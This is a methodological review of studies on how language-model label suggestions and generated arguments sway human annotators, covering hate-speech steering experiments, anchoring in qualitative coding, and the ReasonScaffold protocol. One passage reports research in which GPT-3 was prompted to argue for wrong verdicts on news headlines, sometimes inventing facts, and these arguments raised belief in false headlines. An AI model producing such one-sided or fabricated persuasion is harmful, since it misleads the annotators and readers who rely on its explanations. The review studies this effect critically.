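Developers test a classifier by comparing its labels with human labels, often using a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that the humans also gave, with recall, the share of the humans' labels that the model also gave. For a single theme:

> F1 = 2 × excerpts labelled by both / (excerpts labelled by the model + excerpts labelled by the humans)

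A score of 1 means that the two sets of labels are identical, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

Suppose a model assigns a theme to 20 excerpts. Annotators who don't see the model's labels assign it to 10 excerpts, including 6 of the model's 20. The model's F1 score against their labels is 2 × 6 / (20 + 10), or 0.40. A second group of annotators sees the model's suggestions, accepts 15 of the 20 and assigns the theme to 3 other excerpts. The score is now 2 × 15 / (20 + 18), or 0.79. The model's output is the same in both cases, and the score rose only because seeing the suggestions changed the human labels.

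The real scores changed by about as much. GPT-4's mean F1 on the New York themes was 0.47 against the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had read its suggestions as text. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A team that tested a model on labels people had made by reviewing its output would think the model was a far better classifier than if the team had tested it on unaided labels.

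The increase varied a lot by theme, which suggests that workers did not accept every label they were shown. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 on "Health Education & Support", but only from 0.45 to 0.55 on "Unmet community needs". It stayed at 0.81 on "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where workers already agreed with the model.

Suggestions can also change what a social scientist concludes from the labels. By majority vote, unaided workers applied "Basing decisions on data", one of three themes for people's inner motives, to 4 of the 200 New York excerpts. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19. The theme went from the rarest of the three to a tie for second. An analyst counting labels would then report that data mattered a good deal to these speakers' decisions about vaccines. Either the unaided workers overlooked the theme or the assisted workers read it into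 what people said, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

### Whether the workers needed the help

The suggestions may simply have helped untrained people apply a difficult codebook. Workers had to spend only three minutes reading it, and agreement in the pretest was low to medium. There is also some evidence that models handle codebooks better than crowdworkers do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students, 165 crowdworkers and 13 models coded political texts using the same instructions, and the crowdworkers agreed with the students substantially less than recent models did. When the students clarified one vague codebook, their agreement with one another rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. A suggestion might similarly bring a worker's label closer to what the codebook's writers meant.

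The F1 scores fit this reading well, but they fit equally well if each assisted group was drawn toward whichever model it saw. If both groups had converged on one good set of labels, and each model matched 79% of that set with unrelated mistakes, the two models would match each other on about 0.79 × 0.79, or 62%, of the labels. The F1 between GPT-4's labels and Llama's was in fact 0.62.

To decide between these explanations, someone could check whether each group followed its own model on the excerpts where the two models differed. The researchers did not report this comparison, but they released the annotations, so others could make it. They also did not compare the crowd's labels with those of the community workers who wrote the New York codebook and used it to label excerpts. If the suggestions helped people apply the codebook, assisted labels should be closer to the community workers'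 labels than unaided ones are.

Suggested themes seem to influence workers in ways other than helping them with the codebook. All five workers applied 38% of the suggestions when they were highlighted, compared with as few as 28% when the same suggestions were shown as text, even though highlighting adds no information about the excerpt. This difference is suggestive at best, because the reported significance test compares highlighting only with the unaided group.

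Experts who know the codebook well are a better test. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had four policy experts analyse interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first listed the topics that came up. Two worked without help, found 14 and 21 topics, and merged these into a list of 27. The other two started from 22 topics suggested by GPT-4. They mostly grouped or deleted these instead of adding their own, which left them with 14 and 12 topics and a joint list of 12. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20. Five had no counterpart in GPT-4's list, including "Policing and Surveillance", which the experts had firmly defended in discussion.

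With only two people in each group, the difference in list length could come from differences between individuals. The two unaided experts differed from each other by seven topics. The second stage is more informative because each expert worked both with and without help. The experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs of new interviews, one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's topic labels displayed. Average agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa) was 0.439 without the labels and 0.715 with them. Agreement was higher with the labels for every expert and every interview.

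These experts had written the topic list themselves, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the shift. They may still have overlooked topics when working alone, since each paragraph could have several of the 20. They also worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, possibly because they had less to do or because they checked less carefully. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts were anchored, and report a *p*-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. They calculated it by treating the 176 paragraphs in each condition as independent evidence, although the same four people labeled them all.

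### A narrower range of labels

If everyone sees the same suggestion, people who would have read a text differently may give it the same label, so human label variation can disappear before anyone takes a majority vote. The clearest example is the rise in unanimity from 8% to 38% among the New York workers, though it covers only the themes that GPT-4 suggested.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025) reports less narrowing in a pilot study of video. Eighteen volunteers marked events in ambiguous footage and labelled them, for example as normal or abnormal. For half of their videos, they started from a model's proposed segments and labels. They worked 23% faster on these videos, but left only 24% of the proposed segments unchanged and relabelled half. Agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67. The entropy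 of the labels, a measure of their variety, went from 1.18 to 1.17.

The high rate of relabelling is better evidence than the stable entropy that people kept their own views. The entropy measure pools all the labels in a video, so it can miss growing agreement about each moment. Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that the pilot cannot rule out subtler anchoring, since people may edit a proposal without considering a different way to divide the video.

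The range of labels also narrows when researchers discard the texts on which annotators disagree. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a collection of hateful and harmless posts that combine text with images. Their annotators saw a model's labels and explanations for the text and the image separately, then labelled the combination. Agreement among annotators (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.59 to 0.94 after the researchers removed about a third of the posts, most of them for lack of consensus. Kappa is calculated without the model's labels, so neither figure shows whether the model influenced the annotators. Choi and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring agreement with the model.

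### Who corrects a suggestion and who accepts it

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied differences in how readily people accept suggestions, using a task with known answers. Each of 2,784 participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A statement appeared above each table, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually chosen the values themselves, to control which ones were wrong. They called accepting a wrong value undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection.

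A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who were sceptical of AI rejected more values, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. Those who liked AI accepted more wrong values. Beck and colleagues describe these attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics.

The sceptics' advantage may depend on how often the supposed AI was wrong. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, and four of those had wrong values, so rejecting every value would have scored 57% and accepting every value 43%. If nearly all the suggestions had been right, the same scepticism could have made people less accurate.

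Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. The extra work made them reject fewer values, as the researchers had predicted, but it did not make them less accurate. They scored 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for other factors. They accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer right ones. Participants were about equally accurate whether the first three values were all right or all wrong, and whether or not the researchers offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth.

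The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of the values with garbled digits and about 77% of those from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions shown on the screen. Confusion seems a likelier reason for that low rate than deference to AI on tasks that call for interpretation, because only 21% of participants accepted the AI's correct value on another table that needed specialist knowledge. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

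Undercorrection and overcorrection have no direct equivalent for a text that competent readers label differently. But if attitudes to AI affect the labelling of such texts in the same way, the labels a project collects will depend on whom it recruits. Annotators who are enthusiastic about AI would adopt the model's label more often, and sceptics would supply most of the remaining disagreement.

### What a bare suggestion leaves for reasoning to add

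Experiments that suggest only a label don't test whether the model's reasoning would have moved people further, but they show how easily a researcher could give reasoning too much credit. Suppose one group labels texts alone and another sees the model's label with an explanation, and the share of the model's suggestions that a majority chooses is 40% in the first group and 85% in the second. The explanation may have contributed nothing, since GPT-4's suggested themes had an effect that large without any explanation. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers need a third group that sees only the label, as in the factorial design, or they have to hide the label and show only the reasoning.

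An experiment with a third group may still miss a real effect if people accept most of the suggestions given without reasons. When majorities of annotators already adopt 87% of them, explanations can raise that rate by at most 13 percentage points. Individual labels leave more room for a difference, as do themes on which people tend to resist the model's suggestions, such as "Unmet community needs". Explanations could also lower acceptance if they let annotators see that the model has misread the text.

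A bare label can also prompt annotators to think of their own reasons. An annotator who sees "Basing decisions on data" under an excerpt may reread the excerpt for a mention of data, find one and change their label because of it, even though the model gave no argument. Comparing a label alone with a label plus an explanation therefore measures what the model's reasons add to those that annotators come up with themselves.

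## Experiments that explain the same text in opposite directions

Researchers measure a steering effect by showing different people opposing arguments about the same text. Wang and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind on hate speech in 2023, using GPT-3.

### A hundred tweets, argued both ways

The researchers drew 100 tweets from HateXplain. The dataset's three annotators had all chosen "normal" for 25 of these and "hateful" for another 25. They had split two to one on the other 50, with the majority choosing "normal" for half and "hateful" for the other half.

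GPT-3 wrote a brief argument and a step-by-step argument for each label. It also described each tweet's context without being told to take a side. The prompts included four sample explanations that the researchers had picked partly for being persuasive, so the arguments may be more convincing than those of a tool prompted without such examples.

In total, 2,400 people in the United States rated how hateful the tweets were, from 1 to 5. Each tweet came in eight versions: with no explanation, each of the four arguments alone, both brief arguments, both step-by-step arguments, or the context. Three people rated each version, so the total of 2,400 is consistent with each person rating one tweet.

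Raters gave the tweet about banning Nazis 2, 2 and 4 without an explanation, 4, 1 and 4 after a brief argument that it was hateful, and 2, 1 and 1 after a brief argument that it was not. With step-by-step arguments, the ratings were 3, 4 and 1 for the "hateful" side and 1, 1 and 1 for the other. In both formats, the average differed by 1.67 points between the two sides GPT-3 argued, although with three raters per version, one unusual rater could account for much of that difference. The step-by-step argument for "hateful" was also incoherent. Its starting point was that the writer wants Nazis banned, but its conclusion was that the writer was making light of them.

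These are the mean ratings for all 100 tweets, grouped by the majority label in HateXplain. The steering effect is the mean after the case for "hateful" minus the mean after the case against.

| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Brief case for "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Brief case for "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| **Steering effect, brief** | **0.91** | **0.37** |
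| Step-by-step case for "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step case for "not hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| **Steering effect, step-by-step** | **0.56** | **0.58** |
| Both brief cases | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Both step-by-step cases | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

In all four comparisons, people rated tweets higher after an argument for "hateful" than after an argument against it. The largest steering effect, 0.91 points, was bigger than the 0.80-point gap between hateful and non-hateful tweets when people saw no explanation. When the arguments were brief, people rated non-hateful tweets slightly higher after an argument for "hateful" (3.64) than hateful tweets after an argument against it (3.57).

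Step-by-step arguments were not clearly more persuasive than brief ones. Averaged over both kinds of tweet, the steering effect was 0.64 for brief arguments and 0.57 for step-by-step ones. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is a guess, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.3, so either form could have a modest advantage. The step-by-step arguments were also more than twice as long, so the experiment can't separate the effect of form from the effect of length.

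### Comparisons across survey rounds

The researchers collected the ratings in three successive rounds with different people. The first round had no explanations, the second had single arguments, and the third had paired arguments and context. If the first-round raters were harsher or more lenient than later raters, every comparison with the no-explanation group would be biased.

The steering effects don't have this problem, because both of the arguments they compare came from the second round. They are sound as long as people in that round were randomly assigned to one argument or the other. How far each argument moved people from their unaided judgement is less certain. For instance, the brief argument for "hateful" left ratings of hateful tweets almost unchanged (3.94 against 3.96). Wang and colleagues suggest that people already considered these tweets hateful, but the step-by-step argument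 raised their ratings to 4.39, so there was room to go higher. Chance, or harsh ratings in the first round, could partly explain why the brief argument appeared to have no effect.

### Persuasiveness ratings and actual influence

People who saw explanations also rated their quality from 1 to 5. The single arguments averaged between 3.0 and 3.9 for fluency, and between 2.3 and 3.7 for soundness and persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's explanations were fluent, informative, persuasive and sound, but this is too favorable a description of those with the lowest ratings.

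These persuasiveness ratings were a poor guide to which arguments changed people's judgements. On hateful tweets, the brief argument for "not hateful" got the lowest persuasiveness score of any argument, 2.33, yet people rated the tweets 0.39 lower for hatefulness with it than without an explanation. The brief argument for "hateful" got the highest score, 3.60, but didn't change the tweets' hatefulness ratings. Across the eight combinations of argument and tweet type, the correlation between rated persuasiveness and change in the intended direction is about −0.2. There is no sign of a positive relationship, though eight data points are too few to establish a negative one.

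Readers found step-by-step explanations for "not hateful" sounder than brief ones, but not more persuasive. On hateful tweets, the step-by-step version scored 2.88 for soundness, compared with 2.35 for the brief version, but hatefulness ratings fell by only 0.15. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had to produce convoluted reasoning to defend such tweets and that readers were not fooled by it. If so, readers should have rated the step-by-step version as less sound than the brief one, but they rated it as sounder.

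One possible reason for the mismatch is that people score an argument as unpersuasive when they disagree with its conclusion, even if it has made them a little less sure. A reader who would have rated a tweet 5 might rate it 4 after reading a defence of it, and still call the defence weak.

### The claim that people misclassified a fifth of the tweets

Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations could cause people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but the evidence for this figure is weak.

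The researchers counted ratings of 1 or 2 as "non-hateful" and ratings of 4 or 5 as "hateful", then took the majority of the three raters. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of raters who saw an explanation differed from the majority of three other people who rated it in the first round without one. The group without explanations made no mistakes by this measure only because its own labels were the standard.

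Majorities of three often change by chance. Suppose that each rater independently calls a certain tweet hateful with probability *p*. The probability *P* that at least two of three raters do so is

> *P* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

and two separate groups of three reach different majorities with probability 2*P*(1 − *P*). If *p* is 0.6, *P* is 0.648 and the two majorities differ about 46% of the time. If *p* is 0.9, they differ about 5% of the time. A set of 100 tweets with half of each kind would have about 25 changed labels even if nobody had read an explanation. The original annotators had split on half of the tweets in this experiment, so a mixture like that is plausible, and chance alone could have produced the whole 20%.

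A small change in ratings was enough to change the majority label of the tweet about Nazis. The label went from non-hateful to hateful after the brief case for "hateful", although the average rating rose by only a third of a point. After the step-by-step case, the ratings were 3, 4 and 1, which gave no majority because a 3 counts for neither side.

The steering effects hold despite this objection. Chance moves some tweets toward "hateful" and others away from it, but it doesn't make ratings follow whichever argument people read. Of the eight differences between a single argument and no explanation, five were significant at the 1% level. The experiment therefore supports the claim that one-sided explanations move ratings of hatefulness, by around half a point to a point in three of the four comparisons. It doesn't show what share of final labels would change.

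The researchers released the ratings, so readers could estimate that share. They would count the tweets that a majority called hateful after reading the argument for "hateful" but not after reading the argument against it, then subtract the number that went the other way. Chance should add equally to both counts, so the subtraction would remove its effect on average. A second group of 300 people who saw no explanation would also have helped, by showing how many majorities change by chance.

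### Showing both arguments

When people saw both brief arguments side by side, the mean rating stayed within 0.02 points of the mean with no explanation. When they saw both step-by-step arguments, the mean changed by −0.03 on non-hateful tweets and +0.15 on hateful ones, and neither change was significant. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend showing moderators both sides.

An unchanged average does not rule out an effect, however, because some readers may have been swayed by one argument and others by the opposing one. Comparing the spread of ratings with and without the arguments would help show whether this happened.

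Length causes a more practical problem. The paired step-by-step arguments averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the brief pair, and on some phones they ran past the bottom of the screen. Of the 300 people who rated tweets with the long pair, 69 did not scroll through all of it. The case for "hateful" came first, so these people may have read mostly one side. When the researchers excluded these 69 people's ratings, fewer tweets counted as misclassified. But the drop is hard to interpret because only 231 ratings remained for 100 tweets, and many tweets no longer had three raters.

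Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in favour of two-sided displays in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. Their 450 participants reported illegal posts on a mock social network and picked the provision of German criminal law that each post broke, such as the one on hate speech or the one on incitement. This task is less subjective, since the researchers took the cases from German case law and scored each answer as right or wrong. One group saw a highlighted suggestion with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several provisions with none highlighted, and a third had neither.

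On some posts, the researchers made the AI favour a wrong provision. For those posts, 74% of people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46% of those who saw a suggestion. When the AI was right, the figures were 82% and 87%, a difference that chance could explain, and people who saw arguments on both sides took longer (a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204). Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote in their reports.

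The missing highlight may have mattered more than the counterarguments, because the arguments were not balanced. When the AI erred, the wrong provision still had the strongest supporting arguments, and some alternatives had little more than placeholder text. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) is consistent with this. Its explanations compared the AI's suggestion with an alternative but still recommended the suggestion, and people relied too heavily on the AI about as often as they did with one-sided explanations. Mentioning another option may do little to reduce overreliance if the display still recommends one.

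### Whether the verdict or the argument does the work

GPT-3's arguments usually included the verdict, as in "This tweet is hateful because". Wang and colleagues had no group that saw only the verdict, so the steering effects combine the influence of the verdict and the reasons. Two other experiments with opposing advice separated these influences, but their results conflict.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for the same news headlines. Participants rated their belief in each headline from 1 to 5, saw a verdict with or without reasons, and could then revise their rating. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding reasons raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict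 alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding reasons lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, reasons increased the verdict's effect by a little under half. Some of the reasons cited invented facts, such as a bus tour supposedly announced by the organisation in the headline. An argument about a tweet's tone leaves less room for invented facts, because the reader can see the whole tweet.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found no measurable increase in influence when advice came with reasons. The 1,269 participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Those who read ChatGPT's advice with its reasons approved of pushing in 70% of cases when the advice favoured it and 27% when the advice opposed it, a steering effect of 43 points. Without the reasons, the figures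 were 77% and 23%, a steering effect of 54 points. The pattern was similar when the researchers attributed the same advice to a "moral advisor". Participants found the advice more plausible with reasons but were not more influenced by it, which fits the mismatch between persuasiveness and influence in the ratings of tweets.

Judging whether a tweet is hateful is like judging the trolley problem in that people have no facts to look up, and like judging a headline in that they have a particular text to interpret. Neither the trolley experiment nor the headline experiment can measure how much of GPT-3's influence on people's judgments of the tweets came from its reasoning. Repeating the hate speech experiment with a group that sees only GPT-3's verdict could measure this.

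### Explanations for sponsored posts

*Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on a less subjective question, whether an Instagram post is sponsored. That question has a factual answer, since the influencer either received something for the post or didn't, but annotators have to guess it from the caption. Eleven volunteers labelled 200 posts, seven without explanations and eight with them; four did both. In each explanation, ChatGPT picked out key words, such as a brand name or a shopping link, and added a sentence or two of reasoning. Annotators didn't see ChatGPT's label, but the reasoning often implied it.

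The share of posts on which all annotators agreed was 8 percentage points higher with explanations, even though eight people labeled with explanations and only seven without, which makes full agreement harder. The annotators' majority label also matched ChatGPT's hidden label more often with explanations (90.5% of posts) than without (85.5%).

The four annotators who labelled posts both with and without explanations provide the best evidence of influence. Their majority label agreed with ChatGPT's on 78.5% of posts without explanations and 87.0% with them, while the share of posts they called sponsored barely changed, from 53.1% to 54.5%. A general suspicion of influencers would have raised the sponsored share much more, so the extra agreement must have come from changes in both directions that matched ChatGPT's labels on individual posts. However, they saw the same posts twice, and no group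 labelled the posts twice without explanations, so part of the change may have happened anyway.

Bertaglia and colleagues treat higher agreement as higher quality, though they acknowledge that annotators can agree on a mistake. They were able to check accuracy on posts with a disclosure such as "#ad", where the correct label was clear. Accuracy on these posts rose from 90.6% to 93.8%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 32 such posts, so the improvement would be a single post.

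The highlighted words may have been more useful than the reasoning. In a survey afterwards, all eight annotators who had seen explanations said the highlighted words helped them, but only three said the reasoning did. The study can't confirm this difference because no one saw the words without the reasoning. The steering effect can't be calculated either, because ChatGPT argued only one side of each post.

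### Experiments with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 design with a newer model on hate speech, emotion or stance. The half-point to one-point effects were therefore measured with explanations from GPT-3, which often wrote clumsy arguments for its assigned side. A current model could probably argue better for either reading of a tweet, but no experiment of this kind has tested that.

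In the closest recent study, *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowdworkers whether news excerpts leaned left, right or neither. Each participant labelled three excerpts without help, then saw GPT-4o's labels with either one-sentence explanations or longer ones in three points, and labelled the excerpts again. Participants changed 37 of 186 labels after the longer explanations and 14 of 186 after the short ones. Where their first label differed from GPT-4o's, they switched to match it in 32 of 76 cases after the longer explanations and 10 of 68 after the short ones.

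Both groups had the same chance to reconsider, so second thoughts alone can't explain the gap. GPT-4o gave different labels in its short and long answers for 8 of the 60 excerpts, but the result held when those excerpts were excluded. More detail seems to have been more persuasive here, unlike in the GPT-3 experiment. One difference is that GPT-4o explained its own labels, while GPT-3 generated arguments for both sides of every tweet, including the weaker one. But few labels changed, and because the study didn't include opposing arguments, it can't show how far GPT-4o could have moved readers toward labels it hadn't chosen.

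Other studies with newer models mostly measure what people think of the explanations. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated Claude's and Llama-based models' explanations of hate speech. When a model had misclassified a text, they rated the content of its explanation lower but still found the writing acceptably fluent. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (2024), people ranked models' reasons for preferring one argument over another by persuasiveness. Persuasiveness ratings predicted influence poorly in the GPT-3 experiment, so neither result can substitute for measuring how labels change.

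Background information may work differently from argument. GPT-3's descriptions of context mostly summarised the tweet, and people rated them the least informative of its explanations. Even so, ratings of non-hateful tweets were 0.34 points lower with these descriptions than without them (the paper reports a difference of 0.24, which doesn't match its averages). In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three moderators from outside Korea judged 12 Korean comments, then judged them again with model-written notes on the cultural background. Their average score rose from 0.22 to 0.61. The researchers had picked comments that depend on Korean culture, so the moderators lacked facts that the notes could supply. It is much easier for an explanation to help in this case than when two people both understand a tweet but disagree about it.

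Moderators at work may also pay less attention to explanations than people in these experiments, who often had to rate or comment on what they read. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), structured explanations made social media moderators faster, but generic, pre-written ones had no effect. Of the moderators, 80% said they looked at the generic explanations only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored them. If moderators treat a model's arguments the same way, the arguments will influence them most on contested posts, where they are least sure and an argument for either side is easiest to write.

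## Experiments that show the reasoning and hide the label

In ReasonScaffold, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava showed annotators a model's reasons but hid its label so that they couldn't copy it, hoping that they would reconsider the text and still reach their own answer. The paper cites *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* as evidence that annotators adopt the labels a model suggests, even when these are incorrect. ReasonScaffold's annotators reportedly revised only about 1% of their labels yet agreed with one another much more afterwards, and it is hard to see how both results can be right.

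### The protocol and its results

The texts were 500 utterances from conversations, in which people often mix an opinion with a practical request. For the sentiment task, annotators marked each utterance as positive, negative or neutral. For the opinion task, they decided whether it conveyed a personal evaluation, judgement, preference or stance. Each task had four annotators, all fluent in English and experienced in annotation. They worked from the same definitions and examples but did not discuss them, because the researchers wanted to preserve natural differences in interpretation.

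After this unaided pass, a language model (the paper doesn't name it) made up examples of every category for each utterance, to show where it draws the boundaries. It then analysed the utterance step by step, pointing out cues such as hedges, intensifiers and indirect complaints. For "Wow, you actually fixed it this time," the examples might include "Thanks, that did the trick" for positive and "Finally, something works around here" for negative, and the analysis might focus on "actually" and "this time".

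Annotators then reviewed their own labels while looking at this material. The researchers presented the reasoning as an argument that could be wrong, and allowed annotators to change a label only if they had missed a cue or now saw the boundary between categories more clearly.

| | Sentiment | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Average Cohen's kappa, first pass | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Average Cohen's kappa, second pass | 0.98 | 0.85 |
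| Labels revised | 0.74% | 1.05% |

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava call the last row the Annotator Effort Proxy, but it is identical to the revision rate. They acknowledge that it doesn't measure effort or time, since an annotator can study an explanation for a minute and change nothing. They conclude that the reasoning settled a few ambiguous cases and did not change the other labels.

They report that annotators came to agree on "a substantial portion" of the disputed utterances, without giving a number. The kappas allow an estimate. If the agreement expected by chance stayed the same, the share of disagreement that survived the second pass is

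> (1 − kappa after) / (1 − kappa before)

For sentiment this is 0.02 / 0.24, or about 8%, and for opinion it is 0.15 / 0.27, or about 56%. Disagreement between pairs of annotators was therefore roughly 92% lower on sentiment and 44% lower on opinion when they read the model's material. The researchers had picked these tasks because readers may reasonably differ about them, so near-unanimity on sentiment is at least as worrying as it is encouraging. They also advise caution about the 0.98, but because the dataset was small and the setting was controlled.

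### How many revisions a rise in kappa needs

Annotators can't agree more without changing some labels, and there is a limit to how much agreement each change can buy. Cohen's kappa is defined as

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement stays constant, observed agreement has to rise by the rise in kappa times (1 − chance agreement).

Four annotators form six pairs, so 500 utterances produce 2,000 labels and 3,000 pairs of labels. Each label belongs to three of those pairs. A revision does the most for agreement when a lone dissenter joins the other three annotators, which removes three disagreements, or 0.1% of the 3,000 pairs. The revised label is 0.05% of the 2,000 labels. One revision can thus lower average pairwise disagreement by at most twice its share of all labels, and the same ratio holds for any number of annotators. It follows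 that

> revision rate ≥ (rise in kappa) × (1 − chance agreement) / 2

If the categories were equally common, chance agreement would be one third for the three sentiment categories, and the revision rate would have to be at least 0.22 × 0.667 / 2, or 7.3%. For the two opinion categories, chance agreement would be one half and the minimum revision rate would be 0.12 × 0.5 / 2, or 3.0%. Annotators would have had to revise at least 147 sentiment labels and 60 opinion labels, but the reported rates correspond to about 15 and 21.

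The reported rates are possible only if chance agreement was far higher, at least 0.933 for sentiment and 0.825 for opinion. One category would then have to hold at least about 97% of the sentiment labels and 90% of the opinion labels. Allowing chance agreement to differ between the passes barely lowers these minimums, because revising 1% of the labels can't change the category shares much.

The paper doesn't report the category shares. They could be very lopsided, since most of what people say in a practical conversation may well be neutral. If 97% of the sentiment labels were neutral, the rise from 0.76 to 0.98 would come from about 16 utterances where a single annotator disagreed with the others, and in about 15 of them that annotator would have switched to the majority label. The overall revision rate of 0.74% would then be low even though nearly all the dissenting labels were revised.

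The paper's Brier score for sentiment is also hard to reconcile with such lopsided labels. The score is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities for each category and the human consensus, so 0 is perfect. The model scored 0.09, which the researchers take as a sign of good calibration. But if 97% of the labels were in one category, a forecaster could give every utterance the same probabilities and score about 0.07 or better. Unless the Brier score came from a different mix of utterances, either the model did worse than this constant forecast, or the labels were less lopsided and the published kappas and revision rates can't both be right.

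There may be a more mundane explanation. The paper sometimes mentions "the two annotators", although four took part. If the kappas came from a single pair, and that pair made all the revisions, one category would still have to contain about 93% of the sentiment labels, but only 77% of the opinion labels. The paper may also have misplaced a decimal point, though this is only a guess. 0.74% of 2,000 labels is 14.8, which isn't a whole number, whereas 7.4% is 148, just above the minimum for equal categories. However, the paper repeats the lower figure several times.

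The category shares, or preferably the labels themselves, would resolve this question. Without them, the finding that agreement can rise this much with almost no revision is too uncertain to use as the basis for an annotation pipeline.

### The case against anchoring

If the reported figures are correct, annotators kept about 99% of their labels, and the few revisions went in both directions between negative and positive. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava argue that this pattern doesn't look like anchoring. They add that kappa measures annotators' agreement with each other, not with the model, so a rise in kappa can't be directly attributed to the model's dominance.

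The low revision rate is weak evidence because annotators had no reason to change most labels. If an annotator, three colleagues and the model all label an utterance neutral, even a deferential annotator has nothing to revise. The switch rate toward the model would be stronger evidence because it counts only labels that first differed from the model's.

Revisions in both directions also do little to rule out a shift toward the model's label, since a model can favour negative for one utterance and positive for another. The paper doesn't report whether revisions moved toward the model's label. The researchers calculated Brier scores from the model's probabilities, so they could have compared its preferred label with the human labels before and after revision, without any new annotation.

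Seeing a model's explanations may move people's labels toward the model's. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) studied people who wrote prompts for a model that labelled tweets, and found that showing them its explanations sometimes led them to produce labels closer to the model's. Participants still wanted the explanations, partly to understand why the model's labels differed from theirs. One said the explanations had prompted changes to the labelling rules. The influence may have been sensible, but detecting it requires comparing participants' labels with the model's.

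A rise in kappa doesn't prove that the model dominated or that the reasoning clarified anything. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that the reasoning may have introduced shared biases. No control group relabelled without the reasoning, so some of the revisions might have happened anyway.

The protocol also mixes two influences, because annotators saw both the model's examples of each category and its reasoning about the utterance. The examples supplement the codebook and could increase agreement even if nobody read the reasoning. Separating the two effects would require one group that sees only the examples and another that sees only the reasoning.

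Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava say that annotators typically revised labels because they noticed new cues or saw clearer distinctions between categories, as the instructions asked. They don't explain how they established this, though they could have asked annotators to name the cue behind each revision. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure anchoring directly and call for experiments that would.

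### Whether the reasoning gives the label away

All of this assumes that annotators can't infer the hidden label from the reasoning. One way to check is the test in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), under which an explanation leaks its label if an observer can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone.

With a language model as the observer, explanations written by people were estimated to leak the answer about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions. The estimate was about 97% in a set of sentence pairs, where the task was to say whether one sentence follows from the other. Some of these would be lucky guesses, because the questions had only a few possible answers. The people were also explaining labels they already knew, and an explanation that explores the text before reaching a label might leak less. Even so, ordinary explanations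 seem to reveal their conclusions most of the time, and there is no obvious reason why removing the final label from a model's analysis would stop this.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault. An explanation that supports an answer will naturally point to it. Their concern is that an explanation can seem informative when all it does is restate the answer, so they measure how much it helps an observer predict the model's output separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then average the two results:

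> adjusted score = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

The gain is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus the accuracy with the input alone. Weighting the two groups' gains equally keeps the larger group, usually the leaking explanations, from dominating the average.

A study like ReasonScaffold could borrow the first half of this method. Separate readers would guess the model's label from each analysis, and the researchers would then compare how annotators revised their labels after analyses that gave the label away and after those that didn't. If annotators moved toward the model only when the analysis gave its label away, the claim that the label was hidden would mean little. However, an analysis that gives its label away may also make a stronger case for it, which would confound the comparison. The test would also need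 a balanced sample, because if 97% of utterances were neutral, a reader could be right 97% of the time by always guessing "neutral".

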